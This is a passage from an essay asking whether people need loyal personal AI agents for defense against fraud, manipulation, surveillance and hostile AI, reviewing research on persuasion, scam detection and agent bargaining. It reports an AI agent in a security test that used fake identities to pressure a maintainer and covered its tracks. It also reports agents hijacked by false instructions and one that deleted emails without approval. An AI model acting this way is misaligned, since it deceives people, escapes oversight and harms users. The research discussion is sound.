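The advertisement is less clearly an attack. Susser and colleagues think manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, their capacity to decide for their own reasons. They also accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation, as it might in the cafeteria. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that definitions alone can't show that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous, and that the claim needs empirical testing.

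Their objection doesn't fully excuse the lender. A burglar who tries a locked door does wrong even if he doesn't get in, and the lender has similarly tried to get a decision out of a man by going around his judgment. But proportionality depends on how much harm an attack threatens. If the harm to autonomy is uncertain, the advertisement justifies a much weaker response than a fraud does. The man may block the advertisement, but he may not damage the lender's computers. Preventing him from blocking it would be wrong, though less so than disabling his scam filter.

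On the hidden-influence account, an agent could end the manipulation without blocking the loan advertisement, by telling the user why it appeared when it did. He might still borrow the money, but he would take the lender's motive into account.

There is no tally of manipulation like the FBI's figures for fraud, and people cannot report influence they never notice. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied that it had used this to target advertisements but did not deny that it could. The report is evidence only of an ability, and it is rather old. Newer experiments have measured how well AI can change people's minds, which is a related but different ability.

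### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a commercial AI model or a human, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

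The researchers gave the strongest human persuaders several advantages. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group was made up of the crowd workers who had done best in an earlier persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

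| Human persuaders | Points gained over control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI and reread their old conversations to see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims but weren't significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words at a time almost instantly.

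The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, whether they were human or AI. Accuracy seemed to matter less, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

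Whether the AI manipulated anyone depends on why the number of claims mattered, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle this. Each extra claim may have given people another reason to consider, or made them more likely to meet the argument that mattered most to them. In that case the AI was persuading them, only faster than a human could. But people may instead have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The AI's success would then have depended on a mental shortcut they probably didn't notice using, which is much closer to manipulation.

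A campaign that programs an AI to lie to voters is deceiving them. If the AI just gets its figures wrong, nobody intended to deceive them, so the hidden-influence definition doesn't obviously apply. Klenk's emphasis on carelessness fits this case better, at least if the campaign knew its AI was unreliable and used it anyway.

A true and persuasive political message is not an attack, even if it changes someone's vote. Suppose a woman who depends on her local hospital receives a text saying, correctly, that her councillor voted to close it. The sender picked her because she would care, but the message gives her a reason that she can check and reject. She has no right to have her opinions left unchanged. She may tell her agent to delete political texts, just as she may throw away leaflets. But because these texts are not attacks, anyone who stopped the agent from deleting them would not be helping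 an attacker. If the agent deleted this one without asking, in the name of self-defense, it would keep her from learning something she would want to know.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers. The money went to a good cause, but the same ability would be useful to scammers.

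These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted the participants of the three political studies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. This is somewhat reassuring about elections months away, but it doesn't help someone who has already sent money.

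### Cognitive security

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) treats many of these dangers as a single problem of cognitive security, which he defines as people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. He expects AI to weaken it in ways that include persuasive arguments for any position, convincing false information and blackmail. Most of those affected so far were already vulnerable, such as children and the elderly, but he thinks the group will grow as AI improves and could in the worst case include everyone. He adds that governments, AI developers and advertisers have reasons to exploit such weaknesses.

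One of Steinhardt's examples is plainly an attack. Scammers used live fake video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and a finance employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. But he also includes people who became delusional after long conversations with chatbots, some of whom had no history of mental illness, and children who killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them. These harms are worse than most frauds, yet in many of these cases probably nobody was trying to harm the user. A company that sells a chatbot with this effect may wrong its customers in roughly the way a carmaker does when it sells cars with bad brakes.

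Steinhardt's remedies suit that kind of wrong. He wants independent evaluations of AI systems, more openness about how companies train them, and clearer liability for the harm they cause, but he doesn't propose personal agents. An agent that its user talks to all day might be the system that does the damage, so his argument supports a right to protection more clearly than it supports premise 3.

A commenter on his post objected that people never had control over their beliefs, only some influence, which they share with mentors, friends and advertisers. The commenter added that people often benefit when others challenge what they think, and would instead ask that they know about and consent to content designed to change their minds. This proposal resembles the hidden-influence account of manipulation, and it gives an agent a more sensible task than keeping its user's beliefs fixed.

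The Cognitive Security Task Force, a group at Stanford, defends the term "security" in *Rethinking cognitive security*. It considered "cognitive liberty", "cognitive safety" and "mental privacy", but chose "security" largely because people with malicious aims could build technologies that affect the mind. The term suits the Arup fraud but is a weaker fit for the chatbot delusions, because a security problem normally has an adversary.

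### Surveillance

Surveillance here means watching people or collecting information about them without their agreement. It wrongs them when it intrudes where others ought to leave them alone, such as a bedroom or a private letter, even if the watcher never uses what he learns. It also helps with other attacks, since a swindler who knows the name of someone's grandson can impersonate the grandson more convincingly. Its scale is harder to measure than that of fraud because people often don't know someone is watching them, and they have no sum of money to report.

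Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, ask when the law lets people use force against a machine that seems to threaten them or spy on them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones* summarizes an earlier draft of their argument. The law treats robots as property, so people may do things to a robot that they may not do to a human who poses the same threat. They have the most freedom to act when they reasonably fear for their lives, but when they are protecting only property, they generally may not cause more damage than that property is worth.

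By these rules, people may not shoot down a drone that merely crosses a garden, since the trespass does almost no damage and the drone is worth more. In a city, shooting is unreasonable in nearly every case because the drone could fall on a neighbor. The case for force is stronger when a drone hovers at a bedroom window with a camera. Froomkin and Colangelo think people should have quite broad freedom to protect their privacy, because the drone will be gone before any court can help, the harm from its recordings may be hard to undo, and the victim can't know in advance what the operator will do with the pictures. They would even accept some violent responses to a threat that turns out to be slight or imaginary, as long as there is little danger to bystanders.

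Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law, is more doubtful. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he said that people would probably have to face a physical threat to themselves, to someone else or perhaps to their property before they could safely destroy a drone. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh raised the possibility of a drone filming through a window from above a public street. The pictures could be just as intrusive, but the homeowner would have an even weaker legal case for using force. Froomkin and Colangelo compare drones outside the property line to paparazzi and note that the First Amendment may protect some of their photography.

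A hovering drone can be an attack on privacy, but how much force the homeowner may use depends on where it is and what else might be harmed. The same reasoning applies to digital surveillance. Blocking a tracker on a web page is like drawing the curtains, which needs no special justification. Breaking into the watcher's computer to delete the files is more like shooting down the drone. There is even more reason to act quickly in that case, since a watcher can copy data in a second. But the computer may also hold other people's files, and the defender can't easily tell what they are worth. Froomkin points out in GE's *Robot law preventing serious and subtle threats* that the defender has to estimate the drone's value in a split second, which is harder to do for a server in another country.

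Much of the trouble with drones comes from not knowing what they can do. Froomkin and Colangelo want drones to carry markings that show whether they can record pictures, sound or wireless traffic, and a chip that identifies each drone's owner. Falsely declaring a drone harmless would count as fraud or worse. Software could carry similar declarations, which would help an agent distinguish a spying program from an ordinary one. It would also be useful for the agent itself to carry one, since a program that reads its user's mail is well placed to spy on the user for its maker.

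### Hostile AI

Hostile AI in Hotz's narrow sense, meaning AI that people direct against other people, raises no new moral question. A swindler whose software makes a phishing call is liable for what it does. An AI system that acts against people without anyone's instruction is a harder case.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caused an incident of this kind, which it described in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a test 122 times in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

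In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities it had created to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, and found no evidence of real harm.

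AISI had created unusual conditions by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, so the models differed from those available to the public. A mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's intended limits to solve it, but similar behavior also appeared in runs without that mistake. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

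From the maintainer's point of view this was an attack, because someone or something was trying to trick him into harming the people who used his software. It matters little that an AI system may not be blameworthy, because on Thomson's view, being about to violate someone's right is enough to make an attacker liable to defensive force. And if the agent is property, as Froomkin and Colangelo say of robots, the maintainer can block it without first showing that it was guilty.

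AISI's own liability is less clear. It did not intend the attack, but it chose to run capable agents with open internet access and without monitoring designed to catch such behavior as it happened. Philosophers who think responsibility for a risky choice is enough could hold it liable, while those who require blame might not. But the maintainer could not have known that a British government institute was behind the accounts. If he had struck back, he might well have hit the platform that hosted them or somebody else's computer.

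AISI mentions its incident alongside recent ones reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security writer Bruce Schneier also includes it among several in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Most known victims of stray agents in 2026 were organizations. Exceptions include the maintainer in AISI's test and Scott Shambaugh, another software maintainer, about whom an agent published a personal attack. Still, few private people have yet had to defend themselves against an AI system that nobody had directed at them. Fraud is much better evidence that ordinary people need protection now, although AISI thinks incidents like its own could become more common.

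An agent that merely bargains hard isn't hostile in this sense. Suppose a landlord's agent negotiates a new lease with a tenant. It can bargain without tiring, has data on the rent of every similar apartment, and won't go below a certain rent. The tenant ends up paying more than she hoped, but she had no right to the lower rent, just as the baker had no right to keep his customers.

A tenant would have a complaint if her landlord's agent invented a rival applicant, because that is deception. Threatening to withhold repairs that the lease guarantees could be coercion. If the agent inferred from her searches that she was afraid of moving and quietly wrote its messages to make her more afraid, that would come close to manipulation. An agent negotiating for the tenant would have to distinguish these tactics from ordinary firmness, perhaps from only a few sentences. If it treated every refusal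 to lower the rent as an attack, the landlord could say the same of its refusal to pay more.

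## Protection: what a personal agent can do against these threats

Premise 4 holds that a personal AI agent is an effective means of defense. Researchers have mostly measured narrow outcomes, such as how often a language model classifies a recorded call correctly or what an agent pays for a house in a simulation, rather than comparing the losses of people with and without agents. Their results provide fairly good evidence about which parts of a protective agent work, but much less about whether its owner would lose less money.

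### Screening calls

Some phones already have an assistant that answers calls from unknown numbers, asks who is calling and why, and decides whether to put the call through. *FEND* (2026), a study of how automated callers can tell who or what has picked up, gives a rough idea of how common this is. In a random sample of 1,000 of one company's outgoing calls, a person answered 48.1 percent, voicemail took 44.6 percent, and an AI system answered 6.9 percent on the person's behalf. The study doesn't show how well those assistants told honest callers from dishonest ones. *FEND* also warns that an automated caller that mistakes an assistant for voicemail will hang up, and proposes a way for the caller to recognize the assistant and introduce itself, which swindlers could also use.

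Asking callers to identify themselves works well against recordings, which can't answer. *Robocalls* (2026) describes an assistant that does this and was about 93 percent accurate. It also describes Lenny, a bot that plays prerecorded remarks to unwanted callers and can keep them talking for tens of minutes. Callers clearly recognized Lenny as a bot in only 5 percent of calls. If a handful of recordings can fool people for that long, a swindler's conversational AI can probably identify itself convincingly enough to get through.

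A more ambitious agent monitors the call as it happens. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language model that follows the conversation, judges whether the caller intends fraud, and warns the user in time to hang up. The agent has to choose between warning early on little evidence and waiting until the user may already have read out a code. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a review of this research, mentions that trade-off and adds that language models have tended to miss many scams.

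A scam detector can err by missing a scam or by flagging an honest call. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) reports that one model working from transcripts caught 98 percent of the scams and raised no false alarms, but the dataset had only 100 calls. Models working from the audio did worse, mainly because content filters blocked calls with profanity, threats or fake police officers, which are common in real scams.

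Other tests found more errors. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), commercial models had an average false-alarm rate of 24 percent, compared with 2 percent for a model trained for the task. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of several specially trained models missed about 4.5 percent of the scam conversations in one dataset. These figures come from different collections of calls, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

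*SCRIPTMIND* also tested whether warnings help people. Participants went through simulated calls with no alerts, a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, or a running prediction of what a scammer would say next. The single alert did no better than none, and the running predictions worked best. All the participants knew that a call might be fraudulent, so they were suspicious even without alerts. A warning might help more when someone believes she is talking to her bank. Still, the result counts against the simplest kind of agent, which only gives one warning.

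*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that a detector could make useful predictions before a call ended, but could not determine how soon after the fraud began those predictions came. The English calls were scripted and spoken by synthetic voices, without the interruptions, background noise and regional accents of real calls. The study advises against blocking calls automatically and recommends that a person or a set rule review each prediction, since false alarms and missed fraud both do harm.

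### Screening messages

Text messages are easier to collect than calls, so the evidence about them is better. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and their colleagues (2026) gathered 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four language models whether each text looked like a scam, wording the question roughly as an ordinary user might. For comparison, the models also judged a large collection of harmless conversations.

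Llama 3.3, an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can download and run, did best, missing 6.9 percent of the scams and flagging 0.5 percent of the harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8 percent of the scams. A model that its makers had trained specifically to detect fraud flagged 60.2 percent of the harmless conversations, which made it useless. According to Lu and Butler, working spam filters usually keep both error rates below 1 percent, and none of the four models did.

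GPT-5 has since had several successors, and a better prompt might have helped all four models. But the false-alarm rates could also be too low, because the harmless texts were conversations between people. A delivery notice or a real fraud alert from a bank looks much more like a scam than a chat about films does. The service that ran GPT-5 refused to judge almost 4 percent of the scams because of their content. As with the Turkish calls, a scammer could exploit this by adding a few swear words.

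The models handled fake toll notices and parcel messages well, because those follow templates and contain links. They did worst on "wrong number" texts, in which a stranger apologizes for a mistaken message and then keeps chatting, and they also struggled with romance scams. Such conversations can lead to investment fraud, the crime with the largest losses in the FBI's figures. A detector that catches 93 percent of scam texts may therefore prevent much less than 93 percent of the losses. A personal agent could do better by following the conversation over several weeks and reacting when money comes up, but this is only a proposal, and the agent would have to read all of the user's private conversations.

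### How false alarms add up

Suppose a woman receives 50 messages a day, or 10,000 in 200 days, and her agent makes errors at Llama 3.3's rates. The share of its alarms that are false depends on the share of her messages that are scams. The scam shares in the table are assumptions chosen to show this effect, and the numbers are rounded.

| Scams among 10,000 messages | Scams caught | Scams missed | Honest messages flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
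|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 931 | 69 | 45 | 5% |
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 50 | 35% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 84% |

Every row uses the same detector. If *p* is the share of messages that are scams, *d* the share of scams it catches and *f* the share of honest messages it flags, the share of alarms that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. When scams are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and *dp* is tiny, so even a small *f* can make most alarms false. In the last row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent to bring the share of alarms that are false back down to 35 percent.

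Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what the agent does with the messages it flags. If it only labels them, the woman sees a needless warning about every four days. She might find that acceptable, though she might also stop reading the warnings. If it deletes them, she loses an honest message just as often, perhaps from a hospital or a great-nephew. With ten scams in 200 days, the agent deletes more than five honest messages for each scam. If she would have recognized nine of the ten scams herself, it deletes more than 50 honest messages for each scam that would have fooled her. That could still be worthwhile for someone who has already lost her savings once, but not for most people.

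An agent can improve these odds with the same detector by checking fewer messages. Suppose all ten scams come from unknown senders, who account for only 200 of the 10,000 messages. If the agent checks only those 200, it still catches about nine scams but flags only one honest message. However, it would miss a scam sent from a friend's hijacked account. A personal agent is well placed to tell known senders from unknown ones because it can have access to its user's contacts, which a general-purpose filter would also need.

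### Checking a claim through a second channel

Detectors guess from a message's wording, but an agent can often check whether the message is true. Suppose a caller claims to be from the user's bank and says someone is emptying her account. Her agent could get the bank's number from her card or an old statement and ask the bank whether it had called. The number must not come from the caller, because it might belong to an accomplice. The agent would advise her to do nothing until the bank replied. People can do this themselves, but an agent could do it for every unexpected request for money.

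The full procedure is only a proposal. The closest thing to a test is a system for checking suspicious texts, described in the review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026). The system looks up who owns the web address in a message, follows any redirects, takes a screenshot of the final page, and compares what it finds with the brand the message claims to come from. A language model then explains the evidence in plain words, which is more useful than a bare verdict because users can judge the evidence themselves. The explanations made users better at spotting phishing, and users found the system easy to use.

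Checking a link against a list of known threats is much less reliable. Lu and Butler checked 31,288 links from their scam texts on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from more than 70 antivirus programs. No program had ever examined 22,344 of them. Of the other 8,944, 64 percent had never been flagged as malicious. An agent that treated "no record" as "safe" would approve most of these links.

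Second-channel checks work best against impersonation, where there is a real bank or grandson to ask. They do less against a romance swindler who impersonates nobody in particular, or an investment scheme that exists on paper. A user may also already believe the scam and tell her agent to act on it, a situation that *Beyond Belief* (2026) includes in its tests. In one example, the user receives a text about a supposedly lost parcel and asks an assistant to open the link and submit her details. An agent that obeys without checking completes the fraud faster than she could herself.

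### Releasing only the data a task needs

An agent needs to know a lot about its user to be of much use, and anyone who can get it to talk could learn the same things. It can't keep everything secret, because a restaurant has to know about the user's allergy to feed her safely. In 2004, Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers behind the hidden-influence account of manipulation, proposed a better standard called contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information in a given context. Under this standard, the agent may tell the restaurant about the allergy but not about the user's prescriptions, and it may not tell an employer about the allergy.

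Language models apply this standard unevenly. CIMemories tests models that remember past conversations. It uses invented users with more than 100 personal details each and sets tasks for which some details are necessary and others are inappropriate to share. Leading models had violation rates of up to 69 percent, and those that leaked less were often less useful. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. It reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different details each time. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, since the models tended to share either everything or nothing. The increase in leaks over repeated use matters most for a personal agent, which would handle thousands of tasks for the same person.

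*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes surrounding an assistant with three filters, called firewalls, instead of relying on its discretion. In the paper's simulation, the assistant plans a trip for its user and has access to her emails, calendar, purchases and medical data. It negotiates with a travel company's agent, which may be honest or may try to extract private data, delete calendar entries or sell expensive extras.

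The input firewall rewrites the travel agent's messages into a fixed format with fields such as items, costs, dates, availability and additional requests. It also removes the travel agent's reasoning and describes the options neutrally. For example, a message saying that discerning guests always add the premium breakfast, and that only two are left, might become an optional item with a price. This protects against manipulation as well as fraud, because the assistant sees the offer without the language meant to pressure it.

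The data firewall stands between the assistant and the user's files. It passes on only the kinds of information the task requires, and in a more general form. Instead of a medical record, the assistant might receive only the fact that the user can't eat gluten. The assistant then can't reveal the other details to the travel agent, because it never received them. The travel agent also can't manipulate the data firewall, because the firewall has no access to the conversation.

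The trajectory firewall checks each of the assistant's decisions against rules, such as keeping to the budget, and has the assistant try again if a decision breaks one. The rules came from a language model, which read records of honest and malicious test conversations and worked out what the assistant should and shouldn't have done.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, one told to stick to its task and protect data, and one with the data and trajectory firewalls.

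| Aim of the attack | Ordinary assistant | With instructions | With firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain medical data | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Obtain details of past trips | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Obtain purchase history | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Obtain calendar entries | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Obtain an access code | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Delete a calendar entry | 45% | 22% | 0% |

Instructions helped, but usually much less than withholding the data. The travel agent's requests were hard to refuse because they sounded relevant, as when it asked for past purchases to tailor its suggestions. The deletion attack failed partly for the same reason as the thefts. The data firewall hid events outside the travel dates, so the assistant couldn't see anything to delete.

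Upselling was harder to stop. Against a malicious travel agent, the assistant with instructions bought an average of 1.35 extra packages per trip. The full set of firewalls, with rules drawn from all the simulated users, cut this to 0.40. A breakfast package within the budget breaks no obvious rule, but it may use up money the user wanted for a museum, so the system has to judge the purchase against the user's other options.

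Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment 40 times with four invented users, and a language model scored the results, so 0 percent means that no attack succeeded in a small test. The firewalls are language models too, so a clever enough prompt injection might fool the input firewall. The data firewall can also withhold information the assistant needs for a more complicated decision. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for premise 4, because a specific mechanism prevented specific harms and the assistant remained about as good at planning trips when the other side was honest.

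### Bargaining with other agents

Companies and individuals already use agents to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses them to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, an online marketplace. Hard bargaining is not an attack, as the example of the landlord's agent in the previous section showed. But a user expects her agent to protect her money when it bargains, and how well it does so depends partly on the other party's agent.

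Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much money users lose when a weaker model bargains for them in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models bargained for up to 30 rounds over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and the estimated wholesale cost. Compared with deals in which both sides used a strong model, buyers using a weaker model against the strong one paid about 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers doing so received about 7 to 14 percent less.

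Two percent of the price of a $30,000 car is $600, a loss most people could absorb. Some of the other mistakes were worse. One small model accepted deals over its user's budget in almost 12 percent of cases. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than the average for agents with small budgets.

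Several of these losses have simple remedies that don't require a more capable model. A payment card with a spending limit would stop an agent from exceeding its budget, however poor its reasoning. A data firewall could keep the user's full bank balance from the agent, so the agent couldn't reveal it. The user could also give the agent a limit below the most she would pay, though she would then miss some deals she wanted.

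Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers could contact agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities. A purchase that met all the requirements gave the customer a fixed value minus the price, and one that missed any of them lost the customer the price paid. When the search tool showed each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, those models still did better than a strategy of picking the cheapest business with the right items without checking its amenities.

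When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agents favored whichever business replied first. They accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A seller could exploit this just by answering quickly, even without the smarter agent.

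Some businesses also invented awards, made up customer reviews, spread fear about competitors or planted false instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business after reading false instructions. For defense, this matters more than a slightly worse price. A weak agent exposes its user to deception she might have recognized herself, since few people would eat at a restaurant just because its menu told them to.

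Both experiments used simulated goods. Anthropic ran a test with real goods in December 2025 and described it in *Project Deal* (2026). Its AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had an agent that traded on the company's messaging system with a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

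In two of the three versions of the market where no goods changed hands, Anthropic gave each employee an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were more than 12 percent of the average price of about $20, far above the 1 to 2 percent that weak buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' test. A published retail price may protect weak buyers by showing roughly what an item should cost, and a used bicycle has no such price. If so, people with weak agents should be most careful with second-hand goods, repairs and other things without a standard price.

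The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. The disadvantage is hard to notice because someone who sells a broken bicycle for $38 can't know that another agent would have sold it to the same buyer for $65, as happened in one pair of markets. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference either. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic, which sells both models, has some interest in showing that the better one is worth having.

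This makes it hard for users to correct the problem. People usually stop using a product that serves them badly, but only if they can tell. To tell that an agent is weak, a user would need something to compare it with, such as published tests or the prices other people got for the same thing. Pentland's proposal that people pool what they learn about good deals would help with this, perhaps more than with scams.

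None of the three experiments shows that people would do better without an agent. They compare agents with one another or with simple rules, not with people bargaining for themselves under the same conditions. A tenant bargaining alone against her landlord's agent, which never tires, might do worse than she would with a mediocre agent of her own. If she can't afford a better one, she can still limit what it does. It could collect offers until a fixed deadline, put them in the same format and leave the choice to her. That would remove the advantage of replying first and let her see any suspicious claims before she paid.

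## Loyalty: what it takes for an agent to serve only its user

An agent that checks callers' stories and bargains well protects its user only if it does these things in her interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent that finds what its user wants at $425 and at $450, then pays $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on people who act for others.

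Premise 5 is that the agent must be loyal to its user. This is hard to judge without a clearer idea of loyalty, because agents that refuse every kickback could still be loyal in quite different ways.

### Obeying, serving and sharing values

Loyalty can mean obeying the user's instructions, serving her interests or sharing her values. On most errands all three require the same thing of the agent, since someone who asks for a cheap direct flight usually wants one and is better off with one. A reader who replied to Gwern's essay gave an example where they differ, asking whether the agent of a woman addicted to online sports betting should find her better odds or help her stop.

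If a user asks for betting odds, an obedient agent finds them. An agent that serves her interests probably refuses and might block the betting site, but it needs an idea of what is good for her that doesn't come from her latest request. If the company that made the agent supplies that idea, she is living by the company's judgment. It is harder to say what an agent that shares her values would do, because on Saturday night she wants to bet and on Sunday morning she wishes she hadn't. A model trained on her betting history would learn the first preference, and one trained on her diary might learn the second. Gwern's remedy is to ask the user, but her answer depends on the day. She could settle the matter herself by telling the agent on Sunday to ignore any bets she asks for next Saturday, though it would then have to disobey one instruction to obey the other.

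None of these agents would send her to a particular bookmaker for a commission, so all three are loyal in the sense that they act for no competing party. This is the part of loyalty that most writers on the subject care about.

An agent that only obeys its user can't protect her from a swindler she already believes, because she will order the transfer herself. An agent that serves her interests would delay the transfer and check with her bank. An agent that shares her values might do the same, since she never wanted to pay a thief. But either agent could misjudge her and delay a legitimate payment, such as one to an honest builder.

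An agent may disobey its user even when it isn't serving anyone else. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an AI security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. No company or attacker gained anything from the deletions.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

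*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the fullest case that agents will serve someone other than their users. It distinguishes intermediaries that represent one side, as a lawyer does, from those that go between two sides, as a matchmaker does. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance, and in whether they merely pass things along or largely determine what the two sides can do. The paper describes today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely determine what their users can do. eBay, for example, detects and blocks users' attempts to swap contact details, which would let them trade outside the site.

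They expect the first successful agents to be platform agents because the existing economy tends to shape new technology, and platform companies dominate the digital economy. These companies also already have the users, whose activity supplies data for improving agents. They have spent billions on AI and want a return. Challengers such as OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves, and the established companies can buy or undercut smaller rivals.

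Platform agents would make surveillance more harmful. Today's recommendation systems make statistical predictions from the behavior of billions of people. These predictions slightly shift the behavior of a crowd but rarely have much effect on any one person, as the very low click rates on targeted advertisements suggest. A platform agent would draw on years of one person's conversations, which could reveal as much about her as a close friend knows. A lender who guesses from a man's browsing that he is about to miss his rent could be wrong. The maker of an agent with access to his bank account and his emails to his landlord would hardly need to guess, and could word an offer for him alone.

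Kapoor and colleagues also worry about dependence. People who let an agent do their shopping stop comparing prices, so they are less likely to notice that it favors its maker's products. Switching gets harder every year, because a rival's agent would start out knowing nothing about them. An agent that browses for its user also chooses what to show her and how to describe it. And a company could use the methods that keep models from doing harm to enforce its own rules, fair or not, about what customers may do online.

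One proposed alternative is the agent advocate, an agent that the user controls and that represents only her. It might run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a social media site for her, show her the posts without the advertisements, and block attempts to track her. If buyers and sellers each had an advocate, they could deal with each other directly, though they would still need a service to match them.

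Kapoor and colleagues think open-weight models are probably essential for advocates that serve only their users. A small company could build an advocate on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might later change its strategy. The leading open models come from Meta, Google and Chinese companies. The American companies are likely to forbid uses that draw revenue away from their platforms, and the Chinese ones must follow the Communist Party's rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask democratic governments to fund public models and to provide affordable computing power, since good advocates probably won't run on a phone or laptop for some time.

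Models and computing power won't help if websites block agents, as Van Loo says Amazon and others are doing. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make platforms provide a technical interface for authorized agents. Open communication standards and a right for users to move their data would make it easier to switch providers.

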